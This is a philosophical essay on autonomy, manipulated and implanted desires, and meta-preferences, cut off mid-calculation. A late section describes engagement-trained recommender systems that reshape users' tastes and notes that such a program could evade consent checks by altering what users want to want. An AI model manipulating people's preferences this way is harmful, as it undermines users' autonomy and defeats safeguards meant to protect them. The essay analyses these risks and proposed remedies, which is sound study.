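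Ines's love of the piano passes the test because she paid attention to what her lessons were doing and didn't resist. George didn't know what was happening, so his result depends on what he would have done if he had known. He would have poured the coffee away, so his generosity fails. Paula's craving also fails, because she would have poured her drink away too.

It isn't clear whether Victor's craving meets the condition. He kept taking the tablets, but he may well have fought the craving as it grew, perhaps by keeping no bread in the house. If fighting a desire counts as resisting its development, his craving does not meet the condition, although he has no complaint about how it arose. If only an objection to the process counts, the craving meets it, and he is autonomous relative to a craving he would be glad to lose. The condition is clearer if it concerns only the process, but then a desire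 can meet it without representing what the person wants.

Christman thought the person's own attitude should decide whether a process undermines her autonomy, so he didn't draw up a list of bad processes. For any process called a threat to autonomy, he could imagine a person who autonomously wanted her choices to form that way. A woman who can't get up in the morning might ask a hypnotist to make her eager to. It would be odd to tell her that the eagerness isn't hers because hypnosis is on a list. By the same reasoning, if George had always wanted someone to improve him without warning, his generosity would count as his own.

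Christman also denied that a person's present state of mind could replace her history. He rejected Friedman's integration account because conditioning could produce a perfectly coherent set of desires, and even a coherent life if the victim kept developing as her brainwashers had planned.

But history may not be enough either. Mele noted that the 1991 test requires a person to be rational only when reflecting on how the desire developed. A woman might pass because she thought clearly about an ambition at thirty, though she is now too confused to assess it. Christman told Mele privately that he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present as well, and Mele thought this promising. In his published reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman also conceded that he had focused too narrowly on desires.

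### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and stops wanting them. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to introduce adaptive preferences, which have shrunk or shifted to fit what the person can get. Elster thought that adapting in this way undermines autonomy. He did not object on that ground to character planning, in which someone who recognises her limited options deliberately cultivates desires she can satisfy. For example, a man who can't afford to travel might take up birdwatching at the local reservoir, hoping he will come to prefer it.

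The fox and the birdwatcher both change their desires because of what they can't have, so Elster needs to explain why only the fox has a problem. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds several explanations in Elster's book and thinks none of them works as it stands. Elster sometimes calls adaptation a "purely causal process", but deliberate planning has causes too. He also emphasises that the fox is unaware of the change. Yet most desires form unnoticed, including the desire for sleep at the end of the day, and hardly anyone would call those a threat to autonomy.

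Elster also suggests that drives shape adaptive preferences, while meta-preferences shape planned ones. Colburn objects with another of Friedman's cases, in which a wife who wants to have only obedient desires unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. A higher-order desire shapes her preference, but she is hardly a good example of autonomy. Her wish to be obedient may itself be a case of sour grapes, if her society offers little to independent-minded women.

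Elster's contrast is also hard to apply to desires that aren't a response to limited options. If it depends on whether the person consciously brought about the change, it separates Ines, who did, from George and Paula, who did not. Victor chose the tablets but wasn't aiming at the craving, so he resembles neither the fox nor the birdwatcher.

Colburn keeps Elster's idea that something can go wrong when desires form without a person's awareness, but he narrows it. On his account, autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. Deciding for oneself requires endorsement, which means that the person judges the thing valuable or would be disposed to if she reflected. It also requires independence, which rules out influences that make the decision less her own, including covert ones. An influence is covert if it can explain her desire only if it is hidden from her.

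Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of an ice-cream advert during a film and people in the audience come to want ice cream. The frames can explain a customer's sincere desire only while she doesn't know about them. Once she finds out, either she still thinks ice cream is a good idea for reasons of her own, or she is left with a craving she rejects. Similarly, the fox couldn't go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew he thought so only because he couldn't reach them. The birdwatcher, however, can know exactly why he took up birdwatching and still want to do it.

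Ines and Victor both know why they have their desires, so they meet the independence condition. Victor doesn't meet the endorsement condition, because he sees nothing valuable in eating toast at three in the morning. So far, the two conditions match the rows and columns of the table.

George and Paula are harder to classify. A drug that acts chemically can work without being secret. If George would have felt just as generous after his colleague told him about it, the influence was hidden but not covert. Colburn could reply that once George knew, he would either find his own reasons for giving or disown the urge, and the drug would no longer explain a sincere desire. But George might also not care and let the drug keep working. Paula knows where her craving came from, so on Colburn's account the only objection to it is that she doesn't endorse it, which is different from her complaint about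 the spiked drink.

Covert influence may also be harmless. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way. People tend to like a tune better because they have heard it before. A man who learned that this was why he loved an old song might love it a little less, but only a strict theory would count his love as a failure of autonomy.

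It can be hard to tell whether a preference has adapted. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, describes a teenager who would rather be a composer than a philosopher, and a philosopher than a lawyer. She discovers that she lacks the talent for composing, so she chooses philosophy. Her preferences have not adapted, because she ranked philosophy above law all along. Her preference is adaptive only if she convinces herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. Enoch also cites work by the philosopher Peter Railton on people with permanent colostomy bags, who are happier than they had expected but would still rather live without the bag. They have got used to their situation without changing their preference.

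Enoch proposes that adaptive preferences lack autonomy when injustice has helped to cause them. He considers a woman in a very conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. Unjust customs may have shaped what she wants, whereas the would-be composer has only had bad luck. George's generosity isn't adaptive, but drugging a colleague is also an injustice. Extended to his case and Paula's, Enoch's idea would explain what went wrong without relying on what either of them would have resisted. The drawback is that we must know what justice requires before we can tell whose desires are autonomous.

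### Being able to stop

The researcher Nora Ammann calls a change in someone's values legitimate or illegitimate according to how it comes about, whatever the new values are. She provisionally proposes that legitimacy depends on how far the person determines the process, and especially on whether they can slow it down, stop it or redirect it. For example, a man who goes to jazz concerts because he suspects he is missing something can stop going. A woman whom a cult manipulates with drugs and psychological pressure may come to love jazz just as deeply, but she has much less chance of stopping the process.

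Ines could have cancelled her lessons in any week. George and Paula had no control, since they didn't know that anything was happening. Victor can stop taking his tablets, though his breathing might get worse, so he has less control than Ines and far more than George. This approach is attractive partly because control comes in degrees. Someone who comes to love jazz because a website keeps recommending videos about it is somewhere in between. Nobody forced him to watch, but the company chose the videos for its own reasons and may have made it hard to stop watching. It is also easier to find out whether Ines could have cancelled her lessons than to find out what George would have done if he had known.

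But requiring control at every moment would be too strict. Ruth's non-refundable concert ticket was useful because it made backing out hard. Parents who notice after a year that parenthood is changing what they care about can't call it off. If changes like these are legitimate, it must sometimes be enough that the person had a fair idea beforehand of what she was giving up.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also uses the word "legitimate", in discussing how to train AI systems on people's moral judgements when those judgements change. Ideally, developers would take account of legitimate changes and ignore illegitimate ones. To do that, they need to know how a change came about, because someone who answers the same question differently may have reconsidered it or may not have been paying attention.

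### Standards that nobody chose

George would have resisted the drug because he thinks people should make up their own minds. He didn't choose the upbringing that taught him this. If he had grown up among people who admired complete surrender to a teacher, he might have thanked his colleague. Asking whether he approves of his upbringing doesn't help much, because he would judge it by standards it gave him.

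This resembles the regress of higher-order desires, except that it goes back in time. It ends only in early childhood, when the person has no standards for how desires should be formed.

The problem persists into adulthood. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews research on how preferences change, including the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's argument that early-life conditions shape people's core values, and that a society's values change as new generations replace older ones. But people also reorganise what they care about as they age and take on new roles. Acting on a preference can change it too, most often when the preference was initially weak or uncertain. A person's standards for how her desires are formed are presumably no more fixed than her other preferences.

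Christman started from the fact that nobody is self-made, so his test doesn't require Ines to have chosen her upbringing, or even approved of it, as long as she did not resist it and would not have. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, examines a later version of the theory, based on whether a person is alienated from her desires. Enoch notes that for Christman this means whether she feels alienated. On tests of this kind, a desire is the person's own unless she objects to it or to how it arose, so most adults will pass for most of their desires.

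For many purposes, it seems that people can be autonomous without having chosen the source of their standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes an ideal of autonomy, which few people may ever reach, from the basic autonomy that makes someone responsible and able to speak for herself. Any plausible account of basic autonomy has to include most adults, and nobody would have it if it required people to first choose the source of their standards.

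The lack-of-resistance condition is still difficult to apply to childhood. A three-year-old can't pay attention to how her parents are shaping her, so one has to imagine her looking back as an adult, when she would judge their influence by the standards they gave her.

People usually learn several standards from their upbringing, and these can conflict. Suppose that Ines's parents taught her to be honest and also to obey them. At thirty she learns that they kept her obedient by inventing stories about what had happened to a disobedient cousin. She can condemn how they taught her obedience using only the standard of honesty they taught her. She can correct a good deal of her upbringing in this way, without finding a standard that no outside influence gave her.

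### When people learn to approve

Ines has this opportunity because her parents were inconsistent. A more thorough process might also teach people to approve of the process itself. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, shares Friedman's worry that higher-order desires may themselves come from indoctrination. He concludes that people need authentic values, which are formed without coercion or manipulation. The philosopher Robert Young had held that people show autonomy if they can identify with a desire after learning how they came to have it. In a related criticism, Christman replied that some conditioning might be strong enough to control what they identify with even then.

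Asking whether people resist how their desires were formed doesn't obviously help, since successful indoctrination leaves them with no wish to resist. Christman therefore excludes cases where people don't resist because something inhibits their self-reflection. But it is hard to say what inhibits self-reflection. Gerald Dworkin, whom Colburn quotes, gave hypnotic suggestion, coercive persuasion and subliminal influence as examples. He thought a theory needed a principled way to distinguish influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them, and admitted that he had no general account. A school that teaches its pupils to argue, for instance, also affects what they will find convincing.

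An observer can check what happens to people who object. Imagine two villages in which all the adults are happy with their upbringing. In the first, a teenager who doubts the elders gets an answer, and keeps his friends if it doesn't persuade him. In the second, his parents stop speaking to him. The adults' approval is better evidence in the first village, because people there could more easily have come to a different view. This test wouldn't settle every case, since a village might shape its members so thoroughly that nobody ever doubts, and some people who grow up under pressure, as Daniel did in his church, may reach the conclusion they would have reached without it.

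Asking what the person thought beforehand also helps. The woman who wanted to get up early asked for hypnosis before it could affect her judgement, so her request is better evidence that she accepts the process than anything she tells the hypnotist afterwards. But earlier approval isn't decisive, because people don't always understand what they are agreeing to. When Ruth bought her concert ticket, she couldn't yet hear most of what she would later love in the music.

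### Glad of it afterwards

Suppose the colleague gave George the drug for only a month, ten years ago, and George has spent every Friday evening since at a night shelter. He still thinks what his colleague did was outrageous, but he doesn't want to go back to being the man he was. On a strict reading of Christman's test, his generosity isn't autonomous, and nothing he does now can make it so, because he would have resisted its development.

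This seems too harsh. A better approach treats keeping a desire as a process too. The drug started George's generosity, but his friendships at the shelter and his own reflection have kept it going, and he hasn't resisted either. He is like the cinema customer who hears about the hidden adverts and finds that she has her own reasons for wanting ice cream.

That answer holds only if the drug has worn off. If George's colleague were still dosing the coffee, the drug might be causing his contentment as well as his generosity. George would have to go without the drug for a few months to find out.

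His later gratitude doesn't count as permission either. If it did, a drug that changed him more completely would be easier to justify, because it would leave him more grateful. People often welcome a desire but condemn how they acquired it. A pianist whose father locked him in a room with a piano may be thankful for his love of music and still refuse to do the same to his daughter.

Conversely, a person can want to lose a desire without objecting to how it was formed. After five years of lessons, Ines might find that she would rather practise than see her friends, and wish that she cared less about the piano, yet have no complaint about the lessons.

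## Desires implanted by outside agents

The drug in George's coffee made him generous but left most of his mind unchanged, including his conviction that people should make up their own minds, so he could be angry about being drugged. A more thorough manipulator would have changed that conviction too.

### A manipulator who keeps going

Felix works in a shipping office and goes home at five to restore an old dinghy with his daughter. His employer wants him to stay until nine, and has a device that can change Felix's desires without his noticing.

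The employer first gives Felix a strong desire to stay late. Felix wants to get back to the boat, so he has a second-order desire to be rid of the implanted one. But he would object in the same way to a habit of overwork that had developed naturally, and he might not object to an implanted desire that he liked. His second-order desires identify the desires he doesn't want to have, whether or not someone implanted them.

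Since Felix is fighting the desire, the employer adds a second-order desire to have it and a second-order volition that it move him. Felix now wants to stay late and is pleased that he wants to. By Frankfurt's 1971 definitions, the desire is as much his own as the willing addict's craving. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) describes a similar case, in which manipulation makes a woman want to study and want to have that desire. The case seems to be a counterexample to the view that endorsing a desire makes someone responsible for acting on it.

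Felix still has his process desires. He thinks nobody should tamper with other people's minds, and if he found the device he would be furious, much as George was. If he never finds it, a test like Christman's can still reveal his objection, because it depends on what he would have resisted.

So the employer also makes Felix approve of employers who secretly improve their staff. When someone shows him the device, he is grateful, and he has no desire at any level that counts against what happened.

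More questions about his present desires won't help. Suppose that Anton, at the next desk, has exactly the same desires at every level, including the odd approval of secret improvement, but developed them over twenty years of work and reflection. A test based only on present desires must give both men the same result, so either the desires the employer implanted pass or the ones Anton developed himself fail. Asking about fourth-order desires changes nothing, because the employer can copy those from Anton too.

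A careless manipulator might leave traces, such as a pang when Felix sees the half-finished dinghy. But conditioning can also produce desires that fit together perfectly, as Christman argued in his objection to Friedman.

### Ann and Beth

The best-known example of such a thorough change comes from Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers at the same university. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth values many things above philosophy. She has thought about this carefully for years and likes the way she lives. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Neither woman knows about this. When Beth later reflects on her values, she finds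 they fully support a life of philosophical work, and she embraces that life wholeheartedly.

Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, quotes Mele's conclusion that Beth has only "ersatz self-government". Ann developed her values herself, whereas the dean imposed Beth's. Mele adds that Beth's new values are "practically unsheddable", meaning that she can't get rid of them given her actual psychology and circumstances. If she could, Mele would allow that she might be autonomous even if she played no part in acquiring them. But Ann can't shed her values either, so the difference between the two women must come from their histories.

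A devotion to hard work is a fairly harmless value to implant. In another version of the case, the manipulators turn Beth into a psychological twin of Charles Manson, the American cult leader whose followers committed several murders. If she then hurts someone, she acts on Manson's values and approves of her action as he would. Mele doubts that she is responsible in the way Manson is.

### Frankfurt's reply

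Frankfurt holds that Beth is responsible for what she does if she endorses the desires that move her, however invasive the procedure that produced them. His critics find this conclusion absurd. Circumstances that people don't control shape everybody, and Frankfurt thinks it makes no difference whether those circumstances come from natural forces or somebody's plan.

*What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (Sripada 2011) quotes a 1975 passage in which Frankfurt imagines a "Devil/neurologist" who controls someone's mind. The subject isn't free if the neurologist keeps intervening, but may act freely and be morally responsible if the neurologist installs a stable character and then leaves it alone. On this view, Beth may still be free and responsible after the dean's team brainwashes her, as long as they don't keep adjusting her.

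Talbert defends Frankfurt's conclusion without relying on higher-order desires. He agrees that some victims of manipulation aren't to blame. In the film *The Manchurian Candidate*, for example, brainwashed soldiers carry out acts that bypass their values. Another victim might have an overwhelming urge to turn on every radio he passes, though he sees nothing good in having them on. But Talbert thinks both would be blameless even if their condition had arisen naturally, so the manipulation isn't what excuses them.

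Beth is different because her new values inform her judgements about what to do. Suppose her zeal leads her to injure Ann deliberately to hold back Ann's research. If Ann may not blame Beth, she has to treat the injury as if a wild animal had mauled her, although a cool and reflective colleague chose to hurt her. Talbert also finds it implausible that Beth could live for ten years after the brainwashing without ever deserving praise or blame. Mele says she is free of blame only "for a time", but then something has to change during that time to make her blameworthy, and Beth already has an adult's understanding on the first morning.

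This is a good argument about blame. Ann resents the contempt that Beth showed her, and that contempt is real wherever it came from. But the argument doesn't settle whose wishes should count when somebody has to act for Beth. Suppose a friend finds a treatment that would restore Beth's old values, but Beth, who now loves her work, refuses it. The friend can't decide whether to respect the refusal just by knowing that Beth can treat people with contempt. Talbert sets aside a similar question when he says that whether others can press Beth to keep a promise she made before the brainwashing may depend on whether she is still the same person.

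### From brainwashing to an ordinary childhood

Anyone who says that a desire's history matters has to say which histories are bad. The American philosopher Derk Pereboom made this harder with his four-case argument in *Living without Free Will* (2001). He argues against compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything they do.

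In Pereboom's first case, neuroscientists have created a man called Professor Plum and control him with a radio-like device. Just before he starts to reason, they press buttons that make him reason selfishly, and he decides to kill Ms White for his own advantage. Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for moral responsibility. His desire to kill isn't irresistible, and it agrees with his second-order desires. He is acting in character, because the neuroscientists often make him selfish. He would have decided differently in some situations where his selfish reasons were different, and he usually follows moral reasons when he has little to gain by ignoring them. Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum still isn't responsible.

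Pereboom then changes the cause one step at a time. In the second case, the neuroscientists can't control Plum from moment to moment, but they programmed him at the start of his life to reason in this way. In the third, his family and community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to do anything about it. In the fourth, he had an ordinary upbringing in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Each time he has the same kind of desires, reasons in the same way and kills Ms White. Pereboom sees no difference between neighbouring cases that would make Plum responsible in one but not the other. If Plum isn't responsible in the first case, it follows that nobody is responsible in a deterministic world.

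Sripada describes two compatibilist replies. The "soft line" is that the manipulation damages Plum in some way, so he doesn't really meet the compatibilist conditions for freedom. The "hard line" is that if he does meet them, he is free. Frankfurt's 1975 distinction lets compatibilists combine the two, by rejecting the inference from the first case to the second but accepting that Plum may act freely in the second.

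The third case is the most awkward for deciding which desires are a person's own, because it resembles many real childhoods. One could object that manipulation requires a manipulator with a plan. Pereboom replies that Plum seems no more responsible if a machine formed by chance replaces the neuroscientists. That may be right about responsibility, but people can still have a complaint against a planner that they wouldn't have against an accident.

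The writer C.S. Lewis described one such complaint in *The Abolition of Man*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Lewis imagines a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. If the father believes this, he is passing on a standard that he thinks binds them both. If he only finds it useful for his son to believe it, he is conditioning the boy, as a poultry-keeper raises birds for purposes they know nothing about. The son's desires could be the same in both cases, so a test of his present desires wouldn't detect this difference either. But sincerity can't be all that matters, because Daniel's neighbours sincerely believed what they taught him about gay men and still used contempt to teach it.

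*Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* focuses on how a desire is implanted. In its main example, a self-described seduction expert asks a waitress questions that bring back past feelings of attraction, and uses gestures and touches to attach those feelings to himself. He changes her motives without giving her a chance to respond to reasons, even bad ones, which the essay calls bypassing her rationality. He could instead have tried to become someone she had reason to like. A liar doesn't bypass his victim's rationality in this narrow sense, since he gives her false reasons to respond to, though lying is wrong on other grounds.

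The essay uses a modest historical condition. A motive can be autonomous unless other people forced it on the person in a way that evaded or overwhelmed her capacity to manage her own motives. She needn't have acquired it by good reasoning, so even an unreasoned preference for green over blue can be autonomous. Under this condition, Beth's new values aren't autonomous and Anton's are. Plum's childhood training is harder to judge, for the same reason that Christman's test is hard to apply to a three-year-old. The condition is easiest to apply to adults, because they already have standards that someone can bypass.

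### Asking the earlier Beth

If Beth can't identify anything wrong with her new values, one could ask what she thought the day before the brainwashers came. She would have refused the change, for reasons she had spent years refining. Felix would have refused too. The dean can change what Beth thinks now but not what she thought then, although he might destroy the record of it.

A simple version of this test gives earlier selves too much power, because people often change for good reasons in ways they would once have hated. At twenty, Beth may have dreaded becoming someone who cares about pensions, and a heavy drinker may refuse any treatment that would make him want to drink less.

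It is better to ask whether the earlier person would accept the means of change than whether she would accept the result. At twenty, Beth can dislike the idea of caring about pensions and still accept that experience may change her. Just before the brainwashing, she would have let Ann argue with her about the value of philosophy for as long as Ann liked, but she would have refused the dean's method.

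The test gives no answer if there is no earlier person to ask, as with Plum, whom the neuroscientists created. Greg Egan's story *Reasons to Be Cheerful* is a partial case. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr 2018) brings the story into the debate about Frankfurt. The narrator loses his capacity for pleasure after a childhood brain tumour. As an adult, he receives an implant based on the brains of thousands of dead men, and finds that he enjoys almost everything. His doctors then give him controls for setting how much he likes each thing. He agreed to the operation, but he had hardly any tastes of his own to guide the settings, so he has to judge the dead men's tastes by those same tastes. He still seems able to make a life of his own. The story gives Frankfurt's view some support, because it suggests that desires from outside can become a person's own even when the person has no older ones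 to compare them with.

Another difficulty is that someone may have manipulated the earlier person too. If a previous dean had brainwashed Beth into loving her leisure, her refusal would be no better evidence than her present contentment. One would have to look to a still earlier Beth, and the search would end in childhood, as it did for the standards people get from their upbringing.

The earlier Beth's authority may also weaken with time. If her friend finds the treatment after a week, many people would probably favour restoring her old values even though she refuses. After twenty years, she may have written books she is proud of and married someone who shares her love of the work. Changing her back by force would then do to her what the dean did. It's hard to say when restoring her old values becomes worse than leaving the new ones, but after twenty years her own choices have sustained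 the new values, as George's years at the night shelter sustained his generosity.

### Help that the person asked for

The dean would have a better defence if Beth had asked him to make her more like Ann. Stump (1988), in *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will*, considers a request of this sort. She wants to explain the Christian doctrine that God sanctifies some people by acting on their minds to make them morally better. The puzzle is how they could deserve credit for the improvement if God changed them.

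Stump's example is Patricius, a Christian who beats his wife, Monica. He believes this is wrong and wants his desire not to beat her to be his will, but when he is angry he beats her. Realising he can't stop, he prays for help. If God then strengthens the better desire until it wins, Patricius has the will he wanted. She argues that this makes his will freer, since his first-order desires now agree with his second-order desires, and they agree because his second-order desire led him to ask for help.

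She contrasts this with a man who stays in a room because scientists control his will through a device in his brain. In both cases an outside agent changes a first-order desire, but the scientists give the man the will they want him to have, whereas God gives Patricius the will Patricius wants.

A person's request for help in changing their desires also limits how far the helper may change them. The early Christian theologian Augustine prayed to be sexually continent, but with the mental reservation "But not yet." If God had made him continent immediately, it would have gone against what Augustine wanted. Stump infers that sanctification is usually slow, because God can strengthen the better desires only as far as the believer sincerely asks.

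This depends on the request being the person's own. Stump thinks it always is, because in her revision of Frankfurt's theory, a second-order volition must come from the person's own reasoning, even if that reasoning is unconscious or poor. Her example uses two characters from Dostoevsky's *The Possessed*. If Verkhovensky constantly produced thoughts in Stavrogin's mind, Stavrogin would be a puppet and no longer a person. If he did it only occasionally, Stavrogin would consider each thought and accept or reject it by his own reasoning. Either way, Verkhovensky would not have produced a second-order volition in Stavrogin.

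If Stump is right, Felix's employer can't do what the story says he does. Stump's argument seems to rule out implanting a finished approval, but it doesn't rule out implanting the values that a person reasons from. The dean changes Beth's values, and she then comes to approve of long hours through her own reasoning, although the dean could have predicted the result exactly. A manipulator who used this method could also make someone pray for the change he had in mind.

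A genuine request doesn't make a change good, either. Stump discusses Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, who watched newsreels of the destruction in Poland and told himself, "be hard, my heart, be hard." She argues that God could strengthen his cruel desires without violating his free will, because his second-order desires supported them. That follows from her account. She also argues, much less convincingly, that this wouldn't leave him morally worse than he would otherwise have been, because he believed it was wrong to help the Poles and would have gone against his conscience by helping them. By the same reasoning, Huck Finn would deserve no credit for refusing to betray Jim, because he too thought he was doing wrong.

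### What makes people call a manipulated man unfree

Philosophers on both sides of the free will debate tend to agree that a manipulated person seems unfree, but they disagree about why. One explanation is that her desires come from outside her. Another is that people imagine the manipulation has damaged her, for instance by keeping her ignorant or burying her real values. Sripada tested these explanations on non-philosophers.

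In the first study, 240 participants read about Bill, who sees Mrs White jogging in a park. He hates her, thinks calmly about what to do, kills her and afterwards wholeheartedly endorses what he did. Participants also learned that Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination, had planned to take Bill from an orphanage as a baby and raise him to kill Mrs White. The story had two versions, and the adult Bill wants the same thing in both. Half of the participants read that Dr Z carried out the plan without Bill ever knowing. The other half read that another family adopted Bill at the last minute and that he came to hate Mrs White purely by chance.

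When Dr Z had done nothing, 91 per cent of participants agreed that Bill killed Mrs White of his own free will, compared with 36 per cent when Dr Z had raised him.

Sripada then looked at two further sets of ratings. In one, participants rated statements that Bill had corrupted information, for example because nobody had taught him why killing is wrong. In the other, they rated statements that the killing failed to reflect who he was deep down. In the manipulation group, participants agreed with the statements about information 63 per cent of the time on average, and with those about his deep self 38 per cent of the time. People who agreed more with either kind of statement were less likely to call Bill free (correlations ranged from −0.44 to −0.65). In a statistical model of all the answers, these two judgements accounted for 82 per cent of the effect of the manipulation, and the remaining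 effect was not statistically significant.

Sripada concludes that people respond to the damage they think manipulation does, not to the fact that the desires came from outside. Because participants might have misunderstood the story, a second study, with 120 people, added a paragraph saying that Bill had learned about morality, knew the truth about Mrs White and wasn't acting on an irresistible impulse. Sripada takes the two studies to show that a theory of free will can match people's intuitions without a condition about history.

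The evidence for this is weaker than the 82 per cent suggests. Two of the three questions about Bill's deep self mention Dr Z, and one of them says that Bill killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to". Participants could hardly agree with that if Dr Z had never met him, so the question partly measures whether manipulation took place. The same participants also rated both Bill's psychology and his freedom, so someone who had already decided that Bill wasn't free might have explained this by supposing that the real Bill was gentler.

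The choice of murder also matters. Participants who imagined a gentler Bill may have done so because people generally tend to think that others are good deep down, even though Dr Z started with a baby and no earlier Bill had held different values. A useful follow-up would repeat the study with a man whom Dr Z had raised to be generous. If people respond to damage, they should have little doubt about his freedom, but if they respond to the outside source, they should doubt it as much as they doubted the murderer's.

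### Programs that change what people want

Recommender systems already influence what large numbers of people want, although nobody has brainwashers like the dean's. A company typically trains such a system to keep users clicking or watching. This training can reward the system for changing users' tastes, since users with narrower and more predictable tastes are easier to serve. The change can happen without anyone at the company intending it, and Ashton and Franklin cite simulations in which users' tastes shift this way.

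Researchers have proposed three technical remedies for programs that change users' preferences through the content they select. The first has the program choose content to suit the preferences a user would have had if she had never used it. The second penalises changes in her preferences that differ from those that would occur if the program showed her items at random. The third stops the program from using changes in her preferences as a means to its goal.

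Ashton and Franklin think all three fail because they depend on what caused the change, not on whether the user wanted it. Suppose two people start watching hours of boxing after the same recommendations. One is delighted to have found a new sport, and the other is ashamed of enjoying it and wishes he didn't. Their viewing records could be identical, like Felix's and Anton's desires, so no analysis of those records can show which change was welcome. A program can also fail users by leaving their tastes unchanged. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A program that learned only from his choices would never recommend them to him.

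One proposal is that a program could predict how a recommendation would change a user and ask her before making it, somewhat as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. The program could also tell her that she seems to like musicals from the 1970s, and let her say whether she really likes them or the pattern is an accident.

These questions would catch some unwelcome changes, but Ashton and Franklin admit that a program could evade them by changing what people want to want (their meta-preferences). It would then have the user's permission for everything that followed. They say meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant nearby may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change both. How easily a recommender system could change meta-preferences is an open question.

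Experiments on social media show real but limited effects on users. *Constructive Alignment* cites a study of 689,003 Facebook users, in which altering the emotional content of people's feeds produced a tiny change in the emotions they expressed in their posts. In another experiment, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised, reported greater well-being, and continued to use it less after the experiment ended. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of about 1,200 X users for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Showing people more or fewer hostile political posts shifted their feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

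None of these results establishes manipulation in Ashton and Franklin's sense, because the studies mainly measured moods, attitudes and use, not whether people wanted to change. An average shift of two points could include people who were glad to become less hostile and others who would have objected.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on how far an AI system may change people while trying to serve them. It calls these limits meta-preferences, though they work as rules about which changes are acceptable. Under these rules, a system shouldn't bring a person's wants, goals and values into conflict with one another, and its influence should lead to an outcome she endorses when she looks back on it. The system also shouldn't change her preferences too much or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

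Beth's new values agree with one another, so they pass the rule about inner conflict. The rule about endorsement measures how dissatisfied a person is with the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at the end. Beth is delighted, so she scores very well, and more thorough brainwashing would improve her score further. The rule about factual beliefs doesn't catch the change either, unless the dean also lied to her.

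The rule that limits influence does better, because it compares the person with how she would otherwise have been. For each time t, it measures the gap

Δ(t) = distance between her expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under a baseline

The baseline might be very little intervention or, for a teaching program, what a human tutor would do. The gap must never exceed a fixed maximum, and its total over the whole period must stay within a budget. Beth would otherwise have gone on valuing many things above philosophy, so the brainwashing breaks both limits on the first day. According to the paper, the maximum controls how quickly a system may change someone, but as written it limits the size of the gap at any moment, so it allows a sudden change that stays below the maximum.

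This rule doesn't depend on the person's approval, so a manipulator can't satisfy it by implanting approval. But it has the fault that Ashton and Franklin found in the earlier proposals. It would count against an app that led someone like Ruth to love string quartets, as she had hoped to, and would allow a small change she would have hated. The result also depends heavily on the baseline, which somebody has to choose.

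Comparing the size of a change with what the user said beforehand would deal with some of these problems. Before a music app influences a new user's tastes, it could ask her which tastes she would like to acquire and what methods she would accept, and save her answers. Suppose that a year later her tastes have changed a lot in a direction she didn't ask for, and she says she is happy about it. She may have learned something, or the app may have shaped her approval along with her taste. She could stop using the app for a month, as George could stop taking the drug, and see whether she still approves of the change.

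## Formal models of preferences over preferences

A program that took account of what its users want to want would need a way to represent those wants. Economists and decision theorists have worked on this since the 1970s. They usually discuss preferences, which compare two things, so they speak of meta-preferences instead of second-order desires.

### Ranking one's own preferences

In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli treat it as part of the meaning of strict preference that nobody prefers both A to B and B to A. A smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining, but wishes he preferred abstaining, can seem to violate this condition.

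In *Preference among Preferences* (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974), the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey includes "I prefer A to B" among the things a person can rank.

In *Frameworks for preference* (1974), Jeffrey can model preferences over preferences because he holds that people rank propositions and are themselves part of nature. The American statistician Leonard Savage had said that people rank acts, which he defined as functions from states of nature to consequences. That definition keeps the person who acts separate from nature. On Jeffrey's view, the fact that a man prefers smoking is a fact about the world, like the fact that it is raining, and he can be glad or sorry about it.

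Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey’s Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, describes the notation. Jeffrey uses a connective, "Pref", which joins two sentences into a longer one. The longer sentence can then stand on either side of another "Pref", so the smoker's position is:

smoke Pref abstain

(abstain Pref smoke) Pref (smoke Pref abstain)

The first line compares two things he might do, and the second compares two preferences he might have. He would contradict himself only if he also held the reverse of one of these lines.

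### A smoker in four cells

Illustrative numbers show that the two lines can both be true. The smoker may smoke or abstain, and he may prefer either one, which gives four possibilities. Each has a value for him and a probability:

| | He prefers smoking | He prefers abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| He smokes | value 5, probability 0.60 | value 2, probability 0.10 |
| He abstains | value 1, probability 0.25 | value 8, probability 0.05 |

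He would most like to abstain and be content with that. Abstaining while he longs for a cigarette is the worst possibility. In Jeffrey's theory, the score of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities:

- Smoking: (0.60 × 5 + 0.10 × 2) ÷ 0.70 = 4.57
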